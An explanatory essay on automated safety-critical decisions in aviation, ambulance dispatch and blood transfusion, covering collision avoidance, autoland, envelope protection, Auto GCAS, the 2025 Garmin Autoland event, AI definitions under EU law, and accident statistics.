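# Automated life-or-death decisions in aircraft, ambulance dispatch and blood transfusion, and what they show about AI in high-stakes work

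## In what sense do machines already make life-or-death decisions?

Computers take part in many routine decisions that sometimes determine whether a person survives. Automatic systems have landed airliners since the 1960s, software ranks emergency calls and proposes which ambulance to send, and hospital computers clear blood for transfusion. A decision is life-or-death in this sense if somebody may die when it goes wrong, even if nobody intends harm.

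An automatic landing in fog is probably the most familiar case. The autopilot, which steers according to the crew's settings, follows radio beams down and raises the nose just before the wheels touch. The crew supervise and can break off the landing, but because they cannot see the runway, they judge the landing almost entirely by their instruments.

In call triage, ambulance call handlers ask scripted questions, and software turns the answers into a priority for each call. Suppose two calls arrive in the same minute and only one ambulance is free. One caller's husband has collapsed and is gasping, and the other caller has had stomach pain since the morning. The ambulance goes to the collapsed man, and the other caller may die waiting if the pain comes from a bursting artery.

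Computers also decide whether to release blood for transfusion, and red cells of the wrong group can kill a patient. When a nurse needs red cells for a bleeding patient at night and no laboratory scientist is on site, a computer can compare the patient's recorded blood group and antibody results with the label on each unit, then unlock the refrigerator or keep it locked. This check of the records, called electronic issue, replaces the older practice of mixing samples of the patient's and the donor's blood in a laboratory.

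Some people use cases like these in a general argument about AI in medicine, weapons and other high-stakes work. The argument combines four claims: that machines already make the decisions, that lives depend on those decisions, that this has been so for decades, and that few people object. Each claim can be true of one system and false of another.

That lives are at stake is the easiest part of the claim to accept, though it isn't true in every case. A pilot could have landed by hand on a clear afternoon, and most patients would survive waiting a few more minutes. The software runs the same way whether or not a life depends on the result, and often nobody knows until afterwards which cases were fatal.

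The lack of objection is harder to interpret, because passengers and patients may accept these systems or may not know about them. When researchers have asked patients about AI, they have seemed to care how it is used. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, reports that studies of British transplant recipients found them generally open to clinical AI but wary of its unsupervised use in high-stakes tasks. They wanted clinicians to remain clearly responsible. Similar work elsewhere in the health system found that patients would let AI handle letters and scheduling but preferred that it only support decisions on diagnosis and treatment. These findings don't measure opinion about autopilots or blood refrigerators, but they are a reason not to treat silence as consent.

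### How far the machine may go

Whether a machine "decides" depends first on what happens after it produces an answer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which parts of a task to automate, and how far. It divides a task into gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. For selecting an action, it uses a ten-step scale. At the first step, the human gets no help. At successive steps above that, the computer lists options, narrows them, recommends one, and carries out its recommendation if a person approves. At step six, the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. From step seven, the computer acts without waiting, and the remaining steps differ mainly in how much it tells the human, until at step ten it ignores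 the human.

Three degrees of authority are enough to describe the automated systems used in aircraft, ambulance dispatch and blood transfusion. A system may advise a person, who must then act or approve; it may act unless a person stops it; or it may act alone. The second degree matches the middle of the ten steps only loosely, because an autopilot flies continuously and the crew can take over at any point, so it does not announce each movement and wait for a veto. An autoland that two pilots supervise therefore belongs with systems that act unless stopped. Some small aircraft now carry an emergency version that acts alone once a passenger starts it, for example if the pilot collapses, and lands at a suitable airport with no further human help.

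A single product can have more authority over some functions than others. Computer-aided dispatch, the software that records emergency calls and tracks vehicles, may collect every ambulance's position without human involvement but only suggest which one to send. In the night-time blood example, the computer alone clears or refuses the unit, but a nurse still has to carry it to the bedside and give it to the right patient.

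The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) draw a similar distinction in legal terms. They treat a recommendation as a potential decision that humans will evaluate. A recommendation that the system applies automatically becomes a decision, a term that implies a fully automated process. So a dispatch program makes a recommendation when it proposes an ambulance for a person to accept. If it sent the ambulance without waiting for acceptance, it would be making a decision, even if its ranking code stayed the same.

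That test is perhaps too simple. A dispatcher who accepts every proposal within two seconds has formal authority but may exercise very little of it. Parasuraman and colleagues write in their abstract that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them. A label such as "advisory" therefore describes how a system is designed, not how people behave around it.

### Choosing now, or applying a choice that people made earlier

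A machine can act alone and still have very little to decide. Suppose a hospital allows electronic issue of blood only when the records show two matching blood group results and no troublesome antibodies. The people who wrote that rule made the hard choice of how much evidence of compatibility is enough, perhaps years before the patient arrived. The computer only checks whether the patient meets the rule.

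The people who wrote the computer's rules made only part of the decision. They decided how to treat a class of patients, but never considered the one who is now bleeding. The rules also don't cover everything. If two emergency calls receive the same priority, something must break the tie, perhaps the time of the call or the distance to the nearest vehicle. Somebody may have chosen that tie-breaker carefully, or a programmer may have settled it in an afternoon without noticing that it was a medical question.

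Fixed-rule systems and machine learning differ most clearly in where the formula for a decision comes from. Both can compute a score from the facts of a case and act when the score reaches a threshold. In a fixed-rule system, people wrote both the formula and the threshold, and anyone with access to the software can inspect them. In machine learning, people still choose the threshold, the data and the training method, but training produces the formula, which in a large model may contain millions of numbers that no person wrote.

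A cardiac arrest detector analyzes emergency calls for signs that the patient's heart has stopped pumping. Its developers train it on recordings of past calls whose outcomes they know. Lowering the score needed to trigger an alert catches more arrests but raises more false alarms. People choose that balance in advance, as they do for blood. They have not specified which sounds or words should raise the score, so they can test the detector's results but have no written rules to check them against.

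Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support systems, which process data to help a person decide, back to the 1970s. The early systems relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers added more knowledge of the field. With machine learning, developers gradually moved from writing rules by hand to training systems on data.

### Whether these systems count as AI

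The term "AI" is used inconsistently. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) lists aircraft autopilots among typical applications of AI, alongside autonomous vehicles and industrial robots. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, reserves the term for systems that learn patterns from data. It classes machines that execute fixed procedures as automation, such as an automatic chest-compression device, a powered stretcher and a calculator. The paper also describes the boundary as blurred. Ambulance clinicians described systems that mix learned and rule-based parts, and earlier rule-based clinical software was called AI at the time.

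"Automation" is the safer word because it doesn't imply a particular method. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard from the American aviation regulator, defines it as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. All the systems described so far meet this definition for at least part of their work.

Legal definitions of AI are narrower and depend on the verb "infer". The OECD definition, which many governments have taken as a model, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words. Both definitions allow for different levels of autonomy and of adaptiveness after deployment.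 Under the Act, a system "may" adapt, so software that stops learning when it is released can still be AI.

Unlike the OECD's definition, the Act's definition comes with an explicit exclusion. Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, rules out systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission approved draft guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and issued the formal version that July, largely to explain this exclusion. In the Commission's account, inference covers building a system as well as using it. Machine learning makes inference possible, as do "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which reason from knowledge that human experts have encoded. The guidelines exclude programs that follow fixed instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. They also exclude classical heuristics,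 such as a chess program that searches ahead through possible moves and scores the positions by a formula.

The guidelines name no autopilot, triage script or cardiac-arrest detector, so any placement is a matter of interpretation. The table gives a plausible one.

| System | OECD definition | Article 3(1) with recital 12 | European Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional autopilot | Arguable | Probably outside | Probably outside |
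| Scripted call triage | Arguable | Probably outside | Unclear |
| Learned cardiac-arrest detector | Inside | Inside | Almost certainly inside |

The autopilot turns measurements of height and speed into movements of the controls. On a loose reading of the OECD definition, that is inferring an output from an input. On a strict reading it isn't, because engineers had already worked out how to generate the output and the autopilot only does the calculations. Recital 12 probably excludes it for the same reason. According to one passage of the guidelines, long and settled use may also indicate that a system does only basic data processing. An autopilot fits that test well, but the test is odd because you can tell little about how a system works from its age.

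It is hard to say whether scripted triage counts as AI. A script that sends each set of answers to a fixed priority seems to follow only rules that people defined, but it also closely resembles early expert systems for medical diagnosis. The European Commission counts those as AI because they encode the knowledge of medical experts and draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. Its guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two kinds apart. A program with a reasoning engine that combines rules might count as AI, while a plain lookup table with the same questions and results might not.

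The detector learns from labelled examples, and the guidelines treat such supervised learning as a standard case of AI. However, a very crude detector could still be excluded, because the guidelines leave out systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match.

Whether a system is called AI may not matter much. The guidelines are not binding, the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say, and the Commission itself says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. Wood and colleagues would go further and drop the term from debate as far as possible. They argue that criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another, so people should name the system they mean and what it is for. Their cases are military, but they intend the advice for medicine and other fields too. It ought to apply to praise as well.

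### How long this has gone on

Automatic control of aircraft is older than the electronic computer. Lawrence Sperry, an American inventor, demonstrated a gyroscopic stabiliser near Paris in June 1914, flying past the judges with his hands off the controls. The stabiliser kept the aircraft level but did not navigate or land it.

The usual date for the first automatic landing with passengers is 10 June 1965. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a notice in an aviation engineering journal, records that eighty passengers flew into Heathrow that day on a British European Airways Trident, a week after the British authorities had approved its equipment. Airways, an aviation magazine, identifies the flight as BE343 from Paris and calls it the first automatic landing of an airliner in scheduled service. The journal more modestly calls it an "Autoflare" landing. The flare is the raising of the nose just before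 touchdown. A contributor to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum, adds that the weather was fair. The equipment therefore automated a critical few seconds of the flight, on a day when the pilots could see the runway.

Landing in real fog came later, though sources disagree about when. TravelUpdate's *Does anyone remember the Hawker Siddeley Trident?* dates the Trident's first landing in no visibility to 4 November 1966. Another forum thread, *Trident Autoland*, repeats a claim that an Air Inter Caravelle flying from Lyon to Paris made the first commercial landing in Category IIIa conditions (very low visibility) on 9 January 1969. Both can be right if the 1966 flight carried no paying passengers. Blogs and forums are weak evidence for a "first", so these sources support only a rough date of the late 1960s.

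Computerized ambulance dispatch has no comparable founding date. Some American emergency services had computers in their dispatch rooms by the 1970s. In October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched on its first full computer dispatch system, which its managers intended to choose vehicles largely without human help. By the mid-1990s, hospitals in Sweden and the United States were releasing red cells for transfusion after a computer check called the "computer crossmatch".

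"Decades" is therefore fair for all three fields, with about sixty years for landings and about thirty for blood, but only for systems whose rules people wrote. Detectors trained on recordings of emergency calls did not reach ambulance control rooms until the late 2010s.

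## What can an aircraft's computers do without the pilot's consent?

Some aircraft computers can only give pilots instructions, while others can fly the aircraft to an airport that nobody on board chose. Pilots usually consent to a system as a whole rather than to each action, by switching it on, setting its targets, or just taking off in an aircraft that has it. How much that consent means depends on what the system is allowed to do and how easily the pilot can stop it. The collision avoidance system on airliners has the least authority, because on most aircraft it cannot move the controls.

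### Collision avoidance on airliners

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply. The system calculates each aircraft's distance from the delay before the reply, which usually includes the aircraft's height. If a collision looks possible, the system issues a traffic advisory so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed.

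The alerts depend on time more than distance. TCAS II estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed, according to the FAA's booklet on the system. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. Above 20,000 feet the threshold for a resolution advisory is 35 seconds, so it comes when they are 9.3 nautical miles apart (960 × 35 / 3,600). The traffic advisory has a 48-second threshold and comes at 12.8 nautical miles. The thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes, and within about 1,000 feet of the ground the system gives no resolution advisories.

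Plain division works badly when two aircraft close slowly. At 60 knots they would be less than 0.6 miles apart before the 35 seconds began, and a small turn by either pilot could then bring them together much sooner. The software therefore uses a modified time:

t = (r − D²/r) / v

Here r is the range, v is the closing speed and D is a safety distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for a resolution advisory at normal cruising heights. With this correction, the slow pair triggers the order at about 1.4 miles. The fast pair's trigger distance barely changes, from 9.3 miles to about 9.5. The system gives an order only if the aircraft are also close in height or on course to be.

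*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS chooses the order. The system projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point. It then picks the weakest order in that direction that still gives enough separation. In the head-on example, a pilot who responds after five seconds and climbs at 1,500 feet a minute gains about 700 feet before the aircraft pass. The system aims for 600 feet of separation at that height, so 35 seconds leaves only about 100 feet to spare if only one crew responds.

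When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its order. This tie-breaker is arbitrary, but it does no harm because the two orders only need to differ.

Pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, although on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can do it. TCAS II is therefore formally an advisory system. However, pilots learn to follow a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite. Nobody can check the computer's reasoning in five seconds, so in practice the pilot can only follow the advisory or refuse it.

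Pilots have strong reason to obey TCAS. According to the FAA, safety studies estimated that the system reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, though it would also cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. TCAS depends on the other aircraft reporting its height correctly and not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the order, and it can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

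Katz and colleagues report that the mid-air collision rate for jet transports fell nearly a hundredfold between 1970 and 2025, to roughly one per 650 million flight hours. TCAS accounts for only part of that drop, because airlines did not use it widely until the mid-1990s, and radar, transponders and procedures also improved over the same period.

### A table of orders computed in advance

TCAS II consists largely of hand-written if-then rules. As airports grew busier, it produced more nuisance alerts, which engineers found hard to fix. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the alert rate across many kinds of encounter, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

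The designers of its successor, ACAS X, took a different approach. They built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and they put a cost on each bad outcome. A collision has a huge cost and an unnecessary alert a small one. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, a method called dynamic programming, to find the cheapest order in every situation. The calculation has this general form:

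J(s) = minimum over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

J(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s onwards, and a is an order, which can be "no order". C(s, a) is the immediate cost of giving that order. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. The designers store the results in a table, and in flight the unit looks up its current situation.

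Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. In one encounter, the chance of a collision is 1 in 5,000 if the system waits and 1 in 20,000 if it orders a climb now. The expected penalty is 2 points for waiting and 10.5 for the climb, so the system waits. In a more dangerous encounter, the chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The expected penalty is now 100 points for waiting and 20 for the climb, so the system orders the climb. The real table covers a vast number of situations, and its penalties also reflect how acceptable the orders are to pilots and controllers.

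ACAS X also weighs a set of possible positions and speeds for the other aircraft, whereas TCAS works from a single best estimate of where it is. If the estimate is poor, some of those possibilities may be dangerous even though the most likely one is safe.

ACAS X falls between a fixed-rule system and machine learning. People chose the model and the penalties but did not write the individual entries in the table. The system does not learn in flight, and the same inputs always produce the same order. Regulators have accepted this design. The European Union (2025) now requires large turbine aeroplanes to carry either version 7.1 of TCAS II or ACAS Xa, the variant that replaces TCAS II on airliners.

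### The autopilot's feedback loop

An autopilot moves the controls itself, but the crew set its targets. Many times a second, it measures how far the aircraft is from each target and makes a correction that depends on the size of the difference.

Suppose the crew select 10,000 feet while the aircraft is at 9,900. A simple autopilot might command a climb of 5 feet a minute for every foot of error, or 500 feet a minute here. At 250 knots the aircraft travels about 25,300 feet through the air each minute. To gain 500 feet over that distance, its path must tilt up by 500 / 25,300 radians, or about 1.1 degrees, so the autopilot commands the nose up by roughly that much. A second, faster loop compares this command with the measured pitch and moves the elevator, the control surface on the tail, until the two match.

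At 9,950 feet the error has halved, so the commanded climb falls to 250 feet a minute and the pitch correction to about 0.6 degrees. The aircraft levels off gently. If it responded instantly, about 37 feet of error would remain after 12 seconds and less than a foot after a minute.

Under this simple rule, an aircraft that flies into air sinking steadily at 100 feet a minute will settle 20 feet too low, because only an error of 20 feet produces a command strong enough to cancel the sinking. Designers usually add a term that grows for as long as an error lasts, which gradually removes the remaining 20 feet. They also cap the commands, because an error of 5,000 feet would otherwise produce a command to climb at an impossible 25,000 feet a minute.

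Nothing in this loop checks whether 10,000 feet is a sensible height. If the crew select a height below the top of the mountain ahead, the autopilot will fly to that height, and a separate terrain warning system has to alert them. The crew can disconnect the autopilot at any time with a button on the control column or sidestick, so in principle they consent to its actions for as long as they leave it on, provided they are paying attention.

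### Landing when the pilots cannot see the runway

An automatic landing uses the same kind of loop with different targets. One radio beam marks the runway's centreline and another marks the descent path, which usually slopes at three degrees. The autopilot corrects any deviation from either beam. At around 50 feet it stops following the descent beam and uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by timing radio waves that bounce off the ground. The autopilot slows the descent as the height falls, so that the wheels touch gently.

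In the lowest visibility, known as Category III, the crew may continue below 100 feet without seeing the runway, sometimes all the way to touchdown. An airliner approaching at 140 knots on a three-degree path descends about 12 feet a second, so from 100 feet it would hit the ground in about eight seconds if it did not raise its nose. This is hardly enough time for the pilots to notice a fault, work out what has failed and land by hand in fog.

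The equipment must therefore detect its own faults. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that standards for Category III systems require double or triple redundancy in autopilots, altimeters and navigation equipment. The separate channels compute the same commands and compare the results.

An autopilot with two simple channels can detect a fault but cannot identify the faulty channel. When the channels disagree, the autopilot disconnects and leaves the aircraft in balance, and the pilots must either land by eye or climb away. Engineers call this design "fail-passive". With three channels, the two that agree can override the third and continue the landing, which makes the system "fail-operational". Airbus gets the same result with two autopilots, each with its own monitor. If an autopilot disagrees with its monitor, it disconnects and the other takes over.

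The response to a failure depends on how close the aircraft is to the ground. Operators set an "alert height", commonly 100 or 200 feet. If a channel fails above it, the crew break off the approach or continue only to a height at which they must see the runway before going lower. If a single channel fails below it, a fail-operational system completes the landing with the remaining channels. The crew let it, because suddenly switching to manual flying would probably be more dangerous than losing one spare channel.

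Comparison detects a fault only when the channels disagree. If every channel receives the same false measurement, they will all produce the same wrong answer, and the comparison will miss it.

### Envelope protection on Airbus aircraft

Pilots can disconnect an autopilot, but envelope protection stays on while they fly by hand. On a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, the sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The sidestick has no mechanical connection to the wings or tail.

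In an Airbus's usual mode, called "normal law", a pilot who pulls the stick back is asking for a load factor (lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight, measured in g), not directly setting the angle of the elevator. A pilot who moves the stick sideways is asking for a rate of roll. The computers work out which surfaces to move and by how much, and they also limit the manoeuvres the pilot can make.

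With the flaps retracted, the limit is 2.5 g however hard the pilot pulls. The limit on bank is 67 degrees. A level turn at that angle needs just over 2.5 g, since the load factor is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle. If the pilot lets go of the stick at more than 33 degrees of bank, the aircraft rolls back to 33. If the pilot holds the stick fully back as the aircraft slows, the computers raise the nose only until the wing is close to its stalling angle, and the engines go to full thrust automatically. If the aircraft flies too fast, the computers raise the nose even if the pilot is pushing the stick forward.

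These limits let a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead pull the stick fully back and get nearly the best climb available, without checking the airspeed or worrying about a stall. But a pilot may occasionally need to exceed the limits. An aircraft can often survive more than 2.5 g, and bending the wings is better than hitting a mountain. Airbus accepted that its limits would sometimes block a justified command in return for preventing a larger number of mistaken ones. On Boeing's 777, the controls instead become heavier near the limits, and a pilot can exceed them by using more force.

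Envelope protection depends on measurements of airspeed and of the wing's angle to the airflow. The A320 has three sets of air data sensors and computers, and the flight control computers reject a set that disagrees with the other two. If two sets fail, or too few still agree, the aircraft switches to "alternate law", which keeps the 2.5 g limit but removes the firm protection against stalling. After further failures it may enter "direct law", in which the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick, without the protections.

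Pilots can therefore lose the protection just when faulty instruments have already confused them, and this has contributed to fatal accidents. If false measurements agree with each other, the computers can instead push the nose down to prevent a stall that isn't happening. The cockpit has no simple switch for the protection, so the pilots have to turn off some of the air data units, which forces the aircraft out of normal law.

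### A fighter that recovers from a dive by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, goes further and takes the controls from a pilot who has not asked for help. The US Air Force began installing it on F-16 fighters in the mid-2010s. The system finds the aircraft's position by satellite navigation, predicts the path ahead and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground. The pilot then gets the controls back.

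The recovery is designed to start very late. An F-16 in a 45-degree dive at 500 knots loses roughly 1,600 feet while it pulls out at 5 g, plus the height it loses while rolling upright. Starting sooner would leave a bigger margin, but fighter pilots often fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions probably ranks third because pilots would not tolerate a system that kept taking the controls during combat training.

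Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* confirms that the pilot can override the system. An unconscious pilot can't, so the lack of an objection in effect counts as consent. This is a sensible default, because a conscious pilot would almost never want to hit the ground.

In May 2016 a trainee with the call sign Ocho lost consciousness over the American Southwest during a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, repeatedly radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and began a climb. Ocho told Thuloweit that he woke to the instructor's voice, saw the ground approaching very fast and started to pull up himself, but the system had already begun the recovery.

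According to Shapiro, the system already worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents without dividing by flying hours. After accounting for the hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots reacting too slowly or becoming incapacitated, not from combat or mechanical failure.

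In tests that ended in autumn 2010, the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. This is good evidence of reliability, but even if the tests were a fair sample of real emergencies, the results would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1 in 560, at the 95% confidence level.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page with the latest official count available, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. An earlier article from the laboratory counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The company was still using those figures when it announced a sale to Israel, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s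 with anti-crash system*. The sources don't explain the difference, but Lockheed Martin may have counted an incident that the laboratory had not yet added.

Counting saves requires guessing what would have happened without the system. The guess is safer than usual here because Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment, leaving the pilot very little time to recover unaided. The laboratory's other claim, that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from flying an F-16 into the ground, is a projection and deserves more caution. Such crashes account for 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The F-35 has carried the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to its fighters.

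### Garmin Autoland and the landing of 20 December 2025

Auto GCAS takes over for a few seconds, while Emergency Autoland takes over for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start Autoland if the pilot of a small aircraft collapses. Garmin, an American avionics company, won the first approval for it in May 2020. The system can also start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft, and it plans its route around terrain and bad weather (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*).

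Garmin's program chooses an airport with an algorithm that, as The Air Current describes it, weighs fixed facts such as runway dimensions against changing ones such as wind and rain, which it receives by data link. After touchdown, the program keeps the aircraft on the centreline, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. It can't compensate for jammed controls or empty fuel tanks.

Garmin's Autoland had its first complete use in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure, and both pilots put on oxygen masks. At that height people without oxygen can lose consciousness within minutes, so Garmin's equipment treats a loss of cabin pressure as a sign that the crew may be incapacitated. An emergency descent mode and Autoland both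 engaged automatically.

The system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* describes the recorded radio calls, in which a synthetic voice gave the aircraft's position and announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing on runway 30 right in 19 minutes. The tower cleared the King Air to land on any runway and kept other traffic away. The aircraft flew a wide circle, lined up with the runway and landed safely.

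The announcement was wrong, because both pilots were conscious. They could have cancelled Autoland and flown the aircraft themselves, but they left it on. In a statement that AIN quotes, the head of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said they did so because the aircraft was in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on it, and nobody knew why the cabin had lost pressure. Another reason was that the Garmin equipment was "all-or-nothing", so the pilots could not keep only some of its help. They monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

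This was a reasonable argument for leaving the system alone, but the pilots were using it outside its operating limits. The flight manual restricts Autoland to emergencies in which a pilot is incapacitated. The Air Current reports that Garmin persuaded regulators to accept less reliability than they require of an airliner's automatic landing system by arguing that an aircraft with no working pilot would probably crash without it. That reasoning doesn't apply when two pilots are able to fly. Nobody had tested how Autoland compared with pilots like them flying in cloud and ice, which was the comparison relevant to their decision.

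They also had less information and control than supervisors would need. Autoland is not programmed to break off a landing and try again, and the flight manual did not mention this. A pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. Garmin had expected frightened passengers in the cockpit, so it designed the controls to keep them from touching the equipment. It had given less thought to what a conscious pilot might want.

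The event involved more than one degree of authority. Garmin built Autoland to act alone, but with two conscious pilots watching, it became a system that acts unless someone stops it. The pilots did consent, but only after the computer had taken over, and they had to accept all of its actions or none. American rules still made the pilot in command responsible, and they allow that pilot to break any other rule as far as an emergency requires. The Air Current judges that the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame if the landing had gone badly.

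Neither the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nor the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, appears to have published a report on the landing, so the account of the pilots' reasoning comes from their employer. The FAA's statement, reproduced in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, only outlines the event and confirms an investigation. Sweeney and Ali (2025) report in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* that the Board was still gathering information to decide whether to open a case. Meanwhile, the number of aircraft with the system has risen from more than 1,700 at the time of the landing to more than 2,500 by October 2026.

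## What does the accident record of flight automation show?

Flying has become much safer while airliners have become more automated, but accident rates alone can't show how much of the gain came from automation. IATA (2026), the trade association of most large airlines, counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million commercial flights in 2025. The fatal accident rate fell by about 38%, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers only larger jets, reports a 60% fall between the last two decades.

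The totals depend on what each organisation counts. Boeing lists only three fatal accidents in 2025, partly because it leaves out propeller aircraft. In June 2025, Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787, lost thrust and crashed just after take-off, killing 260 people. Boeing and Airbus both leave out this crash because investigators had not yet settled the cause, but IATA includes it.

### How much of the improvement came from automation?

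The best statistical case for automation comes from Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026), which sorts jets into four generations by technology. The third generation, from 1980, introduced electronic displays and computers that manage the route. The fourth began with the A320 in 1988 and added fly-by-wire controls and envelope protection. Over the ten years to 2025, third-generation jets had 0.14 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.04 for fourth-generation jets.

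In that decade, no fourth-generation jet had a fatal accident from loss of control in flight. Envelope protection is designed to prevent this kind of accident, so it probably contributed to that record. But the count of zero depends on the years chosen, because two fourth-generation Airbus aircraft crashed in 2009 and 2014 after their crews lost control.

The comparison also depends on how Airbus classifies aircraft. It puts the Boeing 737 MAX in the third generation because the MAX lacks full fly-by-wire controls, although flight control software played a central part in both of its fatal crashes. Airbus's yearly traffic figures suggest that each generation made very roughly 150 million flights over the decade, so the two rates correspond to about 21 fatal accidents for the third generation and six for the newer one. Moving the two MAX crashes to the newer generation and adding Air India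 171 changes those totals to 19 and nine. The newer jets still have the lower rate, but by a factor of about two instead of more than three.

Newer jets also differ from older ones in their age and in the airlines that fly them. Boeing's figures by aircraft type allow a closer comparison between the older A320 family and its main rival, the 737 Next Generation, which has no comparable envelope protection. Over its service life, the A320 family has had 0.17 hull losses (aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair) per million departures, and the 737 Next Generation has had 0.16. The comparison is a little unfair to the A320, whose record starts about a decade earlier, when flying was more dangerous. Many hull losses also come from overruns and fires, which envelope protection can't prevent. Even so, fly-by-wire alone probably didn't make flying three times safer.

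Simpler automation may have done as much to reduce accidents. Airbus reports that the rate of fatal accidents in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground fell 94% over the last 20 years. Over the same period, the share of flights with terrain warnings and modern navigation computers rose from 68% to 99%. A terrain warning only alerts the pilots, who have to pull up themselves.

Airbus also credits regulation, training and safety culture. In the 1980s, training crews to share work and challenge each other's mistakes became standard practice. Regional differences suggest how much these factors matter. From 2021 to 2025, African airlines' jets had 5.37 accidents per million flights, according to IATA, while North Asian airlines' jets had 0.14. These rates rest on only about three accidents a year in Africa and one in North Asia, but a nearly 40-fold gap is too large to be mostly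 chance. African fleets are older on average, yet nearly all these jets have autopilots and collision avoidance systems. Most of the gap probably comes from maintenance, airports, training and oversight.

### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the speed measurements suddenly disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode with no firm protection against stalling. The aircraft was designed to make both changes when its computers had no reliable airspeed.

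The captain was resting outside the cockpit. The two co-pilots at the controls could see that the autopilot had disconnected and that the speed readings looked wrong, but they had no message explaining why. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, although keeping the same pitch and power would have kept the aircraft roughly level. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The BEA found that the aircraft had left its safe flight envelope less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings became correct again around then.

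A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the software treated the measured angle of the airflow as invalid at speeds below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the measured speed rose and the warning came back. A confused pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

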